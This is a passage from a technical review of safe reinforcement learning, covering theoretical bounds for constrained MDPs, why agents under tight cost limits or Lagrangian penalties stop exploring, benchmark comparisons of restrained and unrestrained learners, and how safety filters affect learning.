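The same dependence on the margin appears in tasks that never end, where the agent maximises its average reward per step. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) again assume a simulator, and their strict bound is 1/ζ² times their relaxed one, where ζ is the margin per step. A margin of 1 over a 100-step episode corresponds to 0.01 per step, so the factor is again 10,000. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor, although part of their lower bound covers only algorithms that sample every state and action equally often.

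An agent needs some of the extra experience just to identify a safe policy, even when there is no reward to earn. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) considers limits on the probability of a bad outcome and constructs problems in which every reward is zero, so all policies earn the same reward. To return an exactly safe policy at least two times out of three, an agent still needs on the order of S × A/((1 − γ)ρ²) samples, where ρ is a margin similar to ζ.

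### Staying within the limit during training

An agent can exceed the safety limit during training and still end up with a policy that satisfies it. Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm returns a mixture policy, under which the agent picks at random one of the policies it followed in training. The mixture's expected cost is the average of those policies' expected costs, so it can satisfy the limit even if many of them exceed it.

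*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem, known as error cancellation. Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent's policies alternate between costs of 20 and 30. The net violation is zero, yet every second episode is 5 over the limit. This happens in practice because algorithms that keep raising and lowering the fine tend to oscillate around the limit. It matters for a car that learns on the road, because driving very carefully in one episode does not undo a crash in the previous one.

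Müller and colleagues give an efficient algorithm of this type and prove that its total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, even when safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. Violations therefore become small in most episodes, but the algorithm may still break the limit.

To rule out violations entirely, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a policy already known to be strictly safe. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, estimates rewards optimistically and safety pessimistically. At first the agent only repeats the known policy, because the algorithm needs data about the environment before it can establish that any other policy is safe.

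Once the pessimistic estimate of the known policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit, policies close to it also pass the safety test. From then on, the agent follows the policy with the highest optimistic return among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. As it collects more data, its cost estimates become less pessimistic, so it can choose from a wider range of policies. With high probability, no policy it follows has an expected cost above the limit, though the cost of a single episode may still exceed it.

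The agent's freedom to explore depends on the gap g between the known policy's cost and the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 in a 100-step episode, and the agent knows nothing about a new policy, so it must assume a cost of 100. If the known policy costs 5, the agent can choose the new one with probability up to 20/95, or about 21%. If the known policy costs 24, that falls to 1/76, or about 1.3%. The bound on OptPess-LP's regret therefore grows at least in proportion to 1/g as the gap shrinks.

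Later algorithms keep this dependence on g but reduce the rest of the bound. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares three algorithms that start from a known safe policy and, with high probability, never break the limit. The table gives the main term of each bound over N episodes, without constants or logarithms.

| Algorithm | Bound on regret |
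|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (2021) | H³ × √(S³AN) / g |
| DOPE (2022) | H³ × √(S²AN) / g |
| DOPE+ (2024) | H^2.5 × √(S²AN) / g |
| Lower bound for any algorithm, even with no cost limit | H^1.5 × √(SAN) |

With 100 states and 100 steps per episode, DOPE's bound is a tenth of OptPess-LP's, and DOPE+'s is a tenth of DOPE's. The designers lowered the bounds by removing unnecessary pessimism. Each algorithm adds an allowance to its cost estimates to cover uncertainty about the environment's transitions, and if the allowance is too large, the agent rejects good, safe policies. Yu and colleagues, who designed DOPE+, proved that a smaller allowance is enough. Du and colleagues' bandit algorithm reduced regret in a similar way.

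If g is a fixed fraction of H, the bound for DOPE+ exceeds the lower bound by a factor of only about √S. When g is small, the loss can be much greater. A known policy that only just meets the limit leaves the agent little room to try anything else, so it is a poor starting point even if it earns a high return.

Dividing DOPE+'s regret by N allows a rough comparison with strict feasibility. Ignoring lower-order terms, the average regret per episode falls to ε after about S² × A × H⁵/(ε²g²) episodes. This is Liu, Li and Yang's strict bound with g in place of ζ and an extra factor of S. No policy can be further below the limit than the safest one, so g is at most ζ. If the known policy is the safest one, the bound for an agent that never breaks the limit is S times the bound for one that only has to comply at the end. If the known policy's gap is a tenth of ζ, the bound for the agent that never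 breaks the limit grows by another factor of 100. These are upper bounds, so the extra factor of S may come from the method of proof.

### Why the agent must know a safe policy

Yu and colleagues justify assuming a known safe policy by pointing out that the agent starts with no information about its environment. For example, suppose the agent presses one of two buttons in each episode. One button has a cost of 1 and the other has a cost of 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The limit on expected cost is 0.4.

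If the agent presses the left button with probability p, its expected cost is p if the left button is harmful and 1 − p if the right one is. These costs add up to 1, so they can't both be 0.4 or less, and any starting policy breaks the limit in at least one case. A safe policy exists in each case, but the agent can't tell which button to press, even if it knows that the margin is 0.4. With a limit of 0.6, pressing a button at random would be safe in both cases, so the agent would have a known safe policy.

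A single press answers the question in this example, so the violation need not last. Liu, Zhou and colleagues obtain a more general result of this kind with a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual. The agent is given a cost below the limit that some policy is known to achieve, but not the policy itself. It starts with an extra-tight limit and gradually relaxes it as it learns. The total violation stays below a bound that does not depend on the number of episodes, and the main term of the regret bound is of the same order as OptPess-LP's. However, this total is a net figure, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones, and the algorithm does break the limit in its first episodes.

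An agent can also confine its violations to an opening phase. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with agents that pursue several goals at once, describes an algorithm that spends its first episodes estimating its environment. It may break the limit during this phase, whose length depends on the length of the remaining training only through logarithmic factors. By the end of the phase, it has found a strictly safe policy, which OptPess-LP assumes is known from the start. With high probability, neither its later exploration nor the policy it returns violates the limit.

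### When the limit applies to every step

A limit on total cost lets an agent make up for a dangerous step with careful ones. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) study a limit on the expected cost of each action. They call an action safe if its expected cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to still offers a safe action. Their agent has no known safe policy, so it breaks the limit at times while it explores. The total excess over the limit, in which safe steps cannot offset unsafe ones, grows at most with the square root of the number of episodes.

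A strict safety limit can make it easier to learn which actions earn the most. If the limit excludes actions whose results depend heavily on chance, the returns of the remaining policies vary less, and the agent needs fewer trials to compare them. Zuo and colleagues construct problems with identical rewards and transitions in which changing only the costs can move the largest variance in return among safe policies anywhere from 0 to H/8. When this variance is zero, their algorithm's regret grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of episodes, rather than with the square root of that number. An agent under a strict limit may therefore learn faster than an unconstrained one in the same environment, if it can find out which actions are safe.

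An agent needs on the order of 1/x² trials to recognise an action whose expected cost exceeds the safety limit by x. That is about 100 trials for an excess of 0.1 and 10,000 for an excess of 0.01. Some actions are harmless in themselves but occasionally lead to a state with no safe action. If an action does so once in 100 times, and the expected cost of the only action available in that state exceeds the limit by 0.1, the agent needs about 100 × 100 = 10,000 trials of the first action to rule it out.

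Zuo and colleagues add up these requirements over all the unsafe actions an agent might meet while following safe policies. In their regret bound, the part due to identifying unsafe actions stops growing once the number of episodes exceeds this sum, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound with a similar part, which remains even if the returns of all safe policies have no variance.

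## Why do some agents stop exploring under a tight cost limit?

The bounds above apply to agents that learn about each state separately and keep exploring until they have enough data. A robot with cameras or range sensors rarely meets the same state twice, so deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to estimate the value of a new situation from similar ones. This makes large tasks learnable, but an accident in one place can also lower the network's estimates for safe places nearby. An agent that expects accidents everywhere may stop exploring and never collect the data that would correct its estimates.

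### A penalty that outlasts the accidents

Most constrained agents have a policy network, which chooses actions, and two critics, which are networks that estimate how much reward and how much cost will follow. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how training compares each action with the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. In simplified form, the update makes an action more likely when

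extra reward − λ × extra cost

is positive. Here λ is the penalty weight, the adjustable fine introduced earlier. Suppose a shortcut brings 2 more points of reward than usual and 0.1 more units of cost. With λ = 5 its score is 1.5, so the agent takes it more often. With λ = 50 the score is −3, and the agent learns to avoid it.

Lagrangian methods adjust λ during training. After each batch of episodes they apply a rule such as

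new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − cost limit)

with zero as the lowest value. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare this rule to what engineers call integral control, in which the response depends on the sum of past errors. Suppose the limit is 25, the step size is 0.1 and a clumsy new agent incurs a cost of 75 in each of its first ten batches. λ climbs to 50. If the agent then brings its cost down to 20, λ falls by only 0.5 per batch and takes 100 batches to return to zero. For much of that time, the agent trains under a penalty that its current behaviour no longer calls for.

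The penalty can also come too late. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that λ stays at zero until the average cost has exceeded the limit, so the agent is penalized only after it has had accidents. Stooke and colleagues reduce both delays by making the penalty also depend on the current violation and on whether the cost is rising or falling.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) points out that with a cost limit of zero, the ordinary rule can never lower the penalty, λ, because the measured cost cannot be less than zero. A low starting value may therefore permit unsafe behaviour for a long time, while a high one can make the agent permanently too cautious.

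### An update rule that learns to stay away

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, calculates a new penalty at every update. It considers only policies close to the current one, because its estimates are unreliable further away. It picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward.

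Wagner and colleagues prove that recovery steps can trap an agent. In a version of their example, the agent first chooses whether to enter a room. Entering earns a reward, but once inside, the agent must choose between a harmless action and one that may do damage. The best safe policy is always to enter and choose the harmless action.

A new agent sometimes enters and sometimes chooses the harmful action, so its expected damage is above the limit of zero and CPO has to take recovery steps. Entering more often would increase the expected damage while the agent still makes mistakes inside, so CPO never raises the probability of entering. An agent that starts by entering 10% of the time can never earn more than a tenth of the best safe return. The proof assumes that CPO knows all rewards and costs exactly, so more data would not help. Since the best policy causes no harm, the whole loss is learning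 loss.

SB-TRPO, the proposed alternative, requires each update to achieve only a share of the largest possible cost reduction (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. The agent can then become safer inside the room without avoiding it. In problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version eventually reaches the best zero-cost policy.

### The early-penalty trap

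An agent can also stop exploring because its early attempts score worse than doing nothing. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a room, and a collision ends the attempt with a penalty of 50. An untrained robot that collides half the time averages −20 per attempt, while standing still scores 0. With practice it might collide only once in 100 attempts and average 9.4. But it must first get its collision rate below 1 in 6 to average more than it would by standing still. If the penalty is 1,000, the rate must be below about 1 in 100. A tighter cost limit has a similar effect because it raises λ.

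The robot in this example judges its present skill correctly and still has a reason to stop practising. Neural networks can add to that reason by overestimating the risk. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) connects this overestimation to primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience on a learning agent. Severe early penalties lower the estimated value of many situations, including safe ones. The agent then visits fewer places and collects new data only from a narrow region, so its low estimates for everywhere else remain.

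They demonstrated this on Island Navigation, a small grid world from 2017 in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. Entering the water ends the episode with a penalty, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. They made four maps with different starts, goals and water cells so that the agent could not memorise one route. The agent was a DQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the return from each action. Its input was an image of the whole grid.

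The DQN agent explored at first, then settled into moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended after 100 steps. Its value estimates were low for every cell, even those far from the water. A second DQN agent, which also received its distance to the nearest water, gave low values to cells beside the water and high values to cells three steps away. It explored more of the island and learned the best policy.

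The first agent got stuck because it could not tell which cells' low estimates were accurate. Penalties alone cannot explain its lost return, because the second agent faced the same ones. Avoiding the water did not require giving up return either, since each map has a dry route to the goal. Island Navigation used a fixed penalty and no cost limit, and the comparison did not include an agent trained without penalties.

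Mani and colleagues tested cost limits by training CPO on AdroitHandPen, in which a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a pen to a target angle. Dropping the pen has a cost of 1 and can happen only once per episode, so a limit of 0.01 allows one drop in 100 episodes. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also became worse at turning it, and at 0.01 the agent learned not to move the hand at all. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since nobody knows how well a hand could do the task while dropping the pen so rarely, but an agent that never moves the hand can't discover whether it could do better.

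As a remedy, Mani and colleagues reset DQN's network from time to time so that it would lose what it had learned from early accidents. The agent then had many more accidents and did not perform much better.

### Telling the agent where the danger is

In most tasks nobody can tell the agent how far it is from danger, so Mani and colleagues had it learn this from its own accidents. After each episode, the algorithm labels every state with the number of steps until an accident. A separate network learns to predict this number as a set of probabilities, such as a 60% chance of an accident within four steps. The agent receives the prediction as part of its input.

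They added this input to four constrained algorithms: CPO; TRPO-PID, which uses Stooke and colleagues' penalty rule; Sauté RL, which shows the agent how much of its cost budget remains; and CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and cutting cost. Each table cell gives the result without the added input, then with it.

| Task and measure | CPO | TRPO-PID | Sauté RL | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
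| Pen turning: return | 4,154 → 7,176 | 4,809 → 5,963 | 3,831 → 4,094 | 7,893 → 8,800 |
| Pen turning: drops in training | 6,667 → 4,797 | 6,629 → 5,311 | 9,100 → 6,316 | 5,752 → 4,626 |
| Driving in traffic: success rate | 9% → 47% | 8% → 12% | 8% → 15% | 22% → 53% |
| Driving in traffic: total cost | 2,715 → 1,997 | 2,471 → 2,001 | 10,170 → 8,682 | 2,966 → 2,889 |
| Reaching goals: return | 6.25 → 11.63 | 2.96 → 7.31 | 3.63 → 4.46 | 7.49 → 10.49 |
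| Reaching goals: cost per 100 steps | 1.61 → 1.49 | 1.09 → 1.07 | 1.08 → 1.05 | 1.58 → 1.51 |
| Pressing buttons: return | 0.91 → 2.21 | 0.15 → 1.38 | −1.45 → −1.01 | 1.47 → 3.12 |
| Pressing buttons: cost per 100 steps | 1.64 → 1.53 | 1.13 → 1.08 | 1.09 → 1.04 | 1.58 → 1.53 |

In all 16 comparisons, the modified agent did better at the task and caused less harm than the original. If the original agents had given up return only to be safe, a higher return should have come with more harm. They must therefore have lost some return because they learned poorly, and this loss was largest for CPO in traffic. Some of the smaller gains could be chance, because the five runs of each algorithm varied widely. No agent was trained without a cost limit for comparison, so it is unclear whether the original agents would have done better without one.

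The added input makes a state at the start of a long one-way track towards an accident look safe, because the accident is many steps away.

Some agents instead underestimate cost. A simple correction is to add a constant to every cost estimate, but *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports that this leads to worse policies. Its algorithm, MICE, stores the dangerous states it has visited and raises cost estimates only near them. Both studies suggest that an agent loses less return when its caution is limited to dangerous places.

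### An agent that takes neither path

A limit on average cost allows rare disasters, so some algorithms limit the average cost of the worst episodes instead. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) found that this extra caution can stop an agent from finding the safe solution.

In the test maze, GuardedMaze, a short path to the goal passes a spot where a guard sometimes stands. The short path costs 2 if the guard is absent and 20 if the guard is there. A longer path always costs 4, and the cost limit is 5. The guard is present in 15% of episodes, so the short path costs 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7 on average, which is within the limit. But it costs 20 in the worst 5% of episodes, so an agent that must stay within the limit even in those episodes should take the long path.

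McCarthy and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only average cost, took the short path every time. WCSAC, a risk-averse algorithm, learned to take the long path in 60% of runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time, and in 30% of runs when it appeared 10% of the time. In failed runs, WCSAC could get stuck and take neither path.

McCarthy and colleagues attribute this failure to WCSAC overestimating the cost of the long path and therefore exploring it too little. The long path stays within the cost limit, so safety does not explain the failure. It also scores better than never reaching the goal. The agent loses 1 point per step for the first 32 steps and gains 16 at the goal, so, ignoring a small bonus in one corner, it scores at least −16 on the long path and −32 if it never arrives.

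ORAC addresses this problem by separating the policy the agent is learning from the one it explores with. It trains several cost critics from different starting points. Where their estimates differ, the agent has too little experience to know the cost. While exploring, the agent assumes that these places have a low cost and a high reward, so it is drawn to them. The learned policy remains risk-averse. ORAC found the long path in 100% of runs with the more frequent guard and in 80% with the rarer one.

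On larger tasks the gains were smaller. In CityLearn, an agent controls a building's temperature and battery and must prepare for power cuts. SAC-Lagrangian earned a reward of −606 but broke the cost limit of 720, with an average cost of 773. The risk-averse WCSAC earned −1,418 with an average cost of 623, and ORAC earned −1,299 with 630. ORAC's better exploration closed about 15% of the reward gap between WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian. The rest could be reward that must be given up to stay within the limit, or further loss from poor learning. On two navigation tasks, the differences in reward between ORAC and WCSAC were within the variation between runs.

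ORAC does not guarantee safety during training, because the agent deliberately visits places without knowing how dangerous they are. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) keeps the optimism but adjusts how far exploration may depart from the learned policy, to control cost during training.

### Restrained and unrestrained learners on the same tasks

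Ray and colleagues included unrestrained learners in Safety Gym, the test suite that OpenAI released in 2019, to show that doing well at the tasks does not automatically make an agent safe. The Lagrangian agents earned, on average, less than half of unrestrained PPO's return. The researchers were surprised to find that CPO did worse than the Lagrangian methods.

In later tests, the loss in return depended heavily on the algorithm and the robot. In a car-driving task from *Saute RL* (2022), the unrestrained agent had a return of 2.96 and an average cost of 19.9. Sauté RL had a return of 2.81 and a cost of 0.2, so it eliminated almost all of the cost and reduced the return by about 5%.

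*GUARD* (2023) compared TRPO, an unconstrained algorithm, with constrained versions of it on robots that had to reach goals among eight hazards. On the simplest robot, TRPO earned a reward of 26.0 with a cost of 6.8, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 26.3 with a cost of 2.1. On a robot arm, TRPO earned 94.7 with a cost of 35.7, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned only 15.5 with a cost of 7.5. But PCPO, a relative of CPO, earned 126.4 on the arm with a cost of 10.2. Because PCPO earned about eight times as much as TRPO-Lagrangian with only slightly more harm, most of TRPO-Lagrangian's shortfall was probably a failure to learn.

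*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, has become a standard test. On eight of its tasks, *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) found that Lagrangian-type methods earned good returns but broke the cost limit a great deal during training. Some of their success may therefore come from unsafe exploration that a stricter method would prevent.

Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero on seven of the harder tasks. Their results give return first, with cost in brackets.

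| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.96 (0.98) | 13 (18) | 7.5 (0.28) |
| Point Push | −1.6 (5.8) | −0.65 (9.3) | 0.43 (8.0) |
| Car Push | −1.4 (4.2) | −0.21 (6.3) | 0.53 (14) |
| Point Goal | −1.5 (9.3) | 0.11 (17) | 2.4 (18) |
| Car Goal | −0.89 (13) | 0.29 (16) | 2.1 (18) |
| Hopper Velocity | 880 (0.0) | 160 (2.1) | 860 (0.0003) |
| Swimmer Velocity | −3.8 (0.02) | 21 (6.3) | 49 (0.87) |

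On Car Circle, SB-TRPO earned almost eight times CPO's return with less harm, so CPO's low return was a learning failure. Most of CPO's updates on this task either did not help increase reward or worked against it, as the theory of recovery steps predicts. On the push and goal tasks, CPO's returns were negative, while a robot that stood still would earn about zero. The comparison is less clear on these tasks because SB-TRPO's higher returns came with more harm. CPO did very well on Hopper Velocity, so a cost limit of zero does not always prevent it from learning.

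Raising the limit from 0 to 15 did not make the other algorithms perform well. On the easier tasks they became less safe without earning much more reward, and on the harder ones they earned modestly more but became clearly less safe. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) found that Lagrangian methods could not earn a reasonable reward when the usual Safety Gym limit was lowered from 25 to 0, and attributed this to unstable training. So a tight limit seems to be only one cause of poor performance.

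### When the unrestrained learner already obeys the limit

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *CRAX*, training unrestrained PPO and seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of 500 million steps each and a cost limit of 25. The table gives average returns, with costs in brackets. The last column shows the restrained method with the highest return among those with costs below the limit.

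| Task and level | Unrestrained PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Best restrained method within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Height 1 | 5,230 (20.2) | 2,793 (6.4) | Sauté: 4,848 (17.3) |
| Walker Pathway 2 | 10,434 (21.8) | 6,823 (20.0) | P3O: 7,461 (19.2) |
| Point Push 1 | 64.5 (227.7) | 26.6 (17.6) | FOCOPS: 64.3 (24.4) |
| Spider Lift 1 | 16.8 (59.5) | 15.5 (9.6) | P3O: 16.6 (12.1) |
| Spider Lift 3 | 15.6 (135.9) | 0.0 (1.4) | P3O: 0.1 (1.4) |
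| Humanoid Velocity 1 | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12.0) | PPO-Lagrangian: 2,443 (12.0) |
| Point Goal 2 | 30.0 (97.3) | 16.7 (7.3) | FOCOPS: 73.3 (24.6) |
| Point Goal 3 | 25.7 (192.7) | 7.0 (18.8) | P3O: 56.0 (23.5) |

In the first two rows, the unrestrained learner met the limit without being trained to and earned more reward than every restrained method. The restrained learners could have used the same policy, so meeting the limit did not require them to earn less. In both cases, the safety constraint clearly left the learner worse off than no constraint.

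The cause is harder to establish. On Humanoid Height, where a robot must walk under a low ceiling, PPO-Lagrangian never exceeded the limit in training, so its penalty weight, which started at zero, should have stayed there. But the algorithm compares cost per step with 25/1,000, the limit of 25 divided by 1,000 steps, and an episode ends early if the robot falls. A short episode might therefore raise the penalty even though its total cost is far below 25. Tomilin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

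Spider Lift requires a six-legged robot to walk while keeping some feet off the ground. With two restricted feet, P3O nearly matched the unrestrained return. With four, the restrained algorithms that met the limit earned almost no return and incurred less than half the permitted cost. Simply using PPO's policy in 17.5% of episodes and PPO-Lagrangian's in the rest would have done better, with an average cost of about 25 and a return of about 2.7. At least 2.7 points of the lost return were therefore learning loss. The other 12.9 could be either learning loss or return that no policy could earn while walking on two feet.

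Humanoid Velocity rewards running fast, and its cost counts steps above a speed limit. Much of the lost reward on this task is therefore probably unavoidable.

The cost limit did not hurt every agent. On the harder Point Goal levels, P3O and FOCOPS earned at least about twice as much reward as unconstrained PPO, and their costs were close to the limit. These levels include solid obstacles, so the penalty for touching them may also have taught the robot not to get stuck. This can only be part of the explanation, because PPO-Lagrangian faced the same penalty and earned far less than PPO.

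### Changing the limit, the penalty or the exploration

If a safety limit lowers an agent's return, loosening the limit should recover the loss. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit lowered return by more than loosening it by the same amount raised it. The best safe return follows the same pattern, so this result is not evidence that the agents failed to explore. With a limit of 25, an agent could use the best policy for 15 in half its episodes and the best policy for 35 in the other half, while keeping its average cost within 25. The best return at 25 is therefore at least the average of the other two.

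*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000. In a car navigation task, every weight reduced the return by at least 25% compared with using no penalty.

Changing how much the agent explores while holding the limit fixed is more informative. Many algorithms give the agent a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. The size of this bonus made a large difference in Tomilin and colleagues' tests of PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push, a task where a robot pushes a block to a goal.

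| Exploration bonus | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 24.6 |
| 0.005 (their default) | 25.3 | 24.6 |
| 0.02 | 70.1 | 25.0 |

The cost hardly changed while the return rose nearly fifteenfold, so most of the default agent's shortfall came from a failure to learn. Making each policy update smaller had an even larger effect, raising the return from 25.3 to 81.2 at a cost of 24.9. These are averages of only three runs, and Tomilin and colleagues did not report the same tuning for unrestrained PPO, which might also have improved. Still, a benchmark that runs a restrained algorithm with settings chosen for unrestrained learning can make the limit seem to reduce the return far more than it does.

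Another experiment let agents explore before imposing the cost limit. On the hardest level of Walker Pathway, where a robot must place its feet between hazards, agents trained under the limit from the start left much of their cost budget unused. Agents that trained without a limit for the first half of the same total experience made better use of the budget and performed better. This approach did not help on Point Goal, and on a task with a robot arm, all but one of the algorithms exceeded the limit after it was imposed.

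## Does blocking unsafe actions slow learning?

A safety filter, unlike a cost limit, stops a dangerous action before the agent carries it out. A filtered agent has few or no accidents, so it is less likely to be kept from exploring, as the DQN agent was on its island. But it never finds out what a blocked action would have led to. How much this slows learning depends on how many harmless actions the filter blocks and on what the agent does instead.

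### How a filter decides

A filter predicts which states each proposed action could lead to and allows the action if all of them belong to a safe set, from which the agent can always avoid failure. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways of handling the other actions. A replacement filter substitutes a safe action that it picks at random or takes from a backup controller. A projection filter carries out the safe action closest to the proposed one. A masking filter removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses.

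Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. A least-restrictive filter blocks only actions that make failure unavoidable, so it lets the car keep its speed until it is 10 metres from the wall. A filter that models the brakes as half as strong makes the car start braking at 20 metres. Both filters prevent the crash, but the more cautious one keeps the car from ever learning a manoeuvre that needs full speed 15 metres from the wall.

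Filters with strict safety guarantees tend to be overly cautious. Krasowski and colleagues point out that such a filter must never accept an unsafe action but may reject safe ones, so the agent can use only the actions the filter can verify as safe.

### When the best safe policy stays within reach

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a least-restrictive filter does not reduce an agent's performance in the long run. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment, so the agent proposes an action and receives the reward for whatever action the filter carries out.

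A least-restrictive filter never changes a safe action, so every safe policy has the same return with the filter as without it. The filter also turns every unsafe policy into a safe one, so no filtered policy can have a higher return than the best safe policy. The highest possible return with the filter is therefore the same as for an agent given the exact safety rules. Because a fixed filter turns one decision process into another, an algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary decision processes also converges in the filtered one.

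Such a filter causes no over-tightening loss, and the learning loss eventually disappears. The unavoidable loss remains, because the theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy rather than the best policy overall.

The proof assumes that every training episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time, and that a perfect filter exists. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. According to Oh and colleagues, exact methods for computing the largest safe set do not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, while the Safety Gymnasium tasks have more than 40 observation dimensions, so they trained neural networks to approximate the filter. The safe set must also rule out failure with certainty. If there is no limit to how strong the gusts hitting a drone could be, no state meets that standard and the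 safe set is empty. Finally, the theorem guarantees convergence only if the learning algorithm already has such a guarantee, and algorithms that use neural networks generally have none.

### What a long-run guarantee leaves out

The theorem does not cover how quickly the filtered agent learns, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) includes a result about speed for an earlier method, which learns its filter during training. The filter uses a critic trained to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure, and biased to overestimate it. The agent samples an action from its policy and carries it out only if the estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

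They describe the method's convergence as no worse asymptotically than that of standard reinforcement learning. In simplified form, their bound on the agent's shortfall in return after T updates is

shortfall ≤ (A + K × sum of the penalties so far) / T

A covers the terms an unrestrained learner would also have. The penalties are the values of the penalty weight λ at each update, and K is a constant that includes the learning rate. If A is 100 and the second term levels off at 900, the filtered agent needs ten times as many updates to reach the same bound. Its shortfall still shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so the method counts as asymptotically no worse.

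Even this result depends on the penalties shrinking to zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that the sum of the penalties is bounded because λ keeps falling. But λ could level off above zero, as one would expect when the safety limit keeps the agent from earning more. The sum would then grow in proportion to T, and dividing it by T would leave a constant, so the bound would no longer guarantee that the shortfall disappears.

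In tests on simulated robots, with a failure limit of 3% per episode, the method earned about as much reward as an unrestrained learner, or more, with far fewer failures. A stricter limit made failures rarer and slowed the rise in reward.

### How a fixed ban can remove the best policy

A filter that blocks too many actions can cause a loss that no amount of training will repair. In the following invented grid, an agent moves one cell at a time and never slips.

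| Prize: 4 points | Start | Ledge | Goal: 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Wall | Pit | Wall |

The only dangerous move is down from the ledge. A least-restrictive filter blocks only that move, so the agent can still learn to cross the ledge and earn 10 points. A cruder filter blocks entry to any cell next to a pit, including the ledge, so the best remaining policy is to turn left and collect 4 points. An unrestrained learner might fall into the pit several times, but it would eventually earn 6 points more per episode than an agent with the cruder filter.

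Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, explains the problem using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The proof that these estimates converge to the correct values requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A static ban, which always forbids the same actions in the same states, breaks this condition. This is harmless when the forbidden action is a fall into a pit, since the best policy never uses that action, but harmful when the ban covers a step on the only route to the goal.

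Chen proposes dynamic pruning, which bans actions depending on how the agent reached its current state. In one example on a 4×4 grid, the agent may not move right twice in a row. It can't move right from a cell it just entered by moving right, but it can if it entered that cell from below, so over many visits it can try every action in every cell. Under another rule, the agent may move right only if its last two moves were up. It can never move right in the lower two rows, so it can't learn what those moves are worth.

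Dynamic pruning preserves the agent's knowledge of the unrestricted problem. Under Chen's first rule, an agent could learn that moving right three times is best, but it could act on this only once the rule no longer applied. Chen can check in advance whether a rule lets the agent try every action, but only in fully known environments with no randomness.

### When different proposals have the same result

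Projection can keep an agent from learning how far its proposals are from a good action. Suppose a drone's safe thrust settings run from 0 to 5 and the best is 3. If the drone proposes 7, 8 or 9, the filter applies 5, so all three proposals earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. An accurate critic gives all three proposals the same value, so the update doesn't push the thrust lower, and the drone may never reach 3.

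They illustrated this with a simulated quadrotor in a single state, training a critic on random actions and then using it to improve a policy over 50 updates. Without a filter, the policy reached the best safe action. With a filter, it settled on an unsafe proposal that the filter would have turned into a suboptimal safe action. The best achievable return was the same in both cases, so the shortfall came from learning. A less accurate critic can reduce the problem, because its errors give the policy a gradient to follow.

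The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the one the filter applies. With a squared distance and a weight of 1, the drone loses 9 points for proposing 8 and 4 points for proposing 7, so it learns to lower its thrust until its proposals are safe and the penalty is zero.

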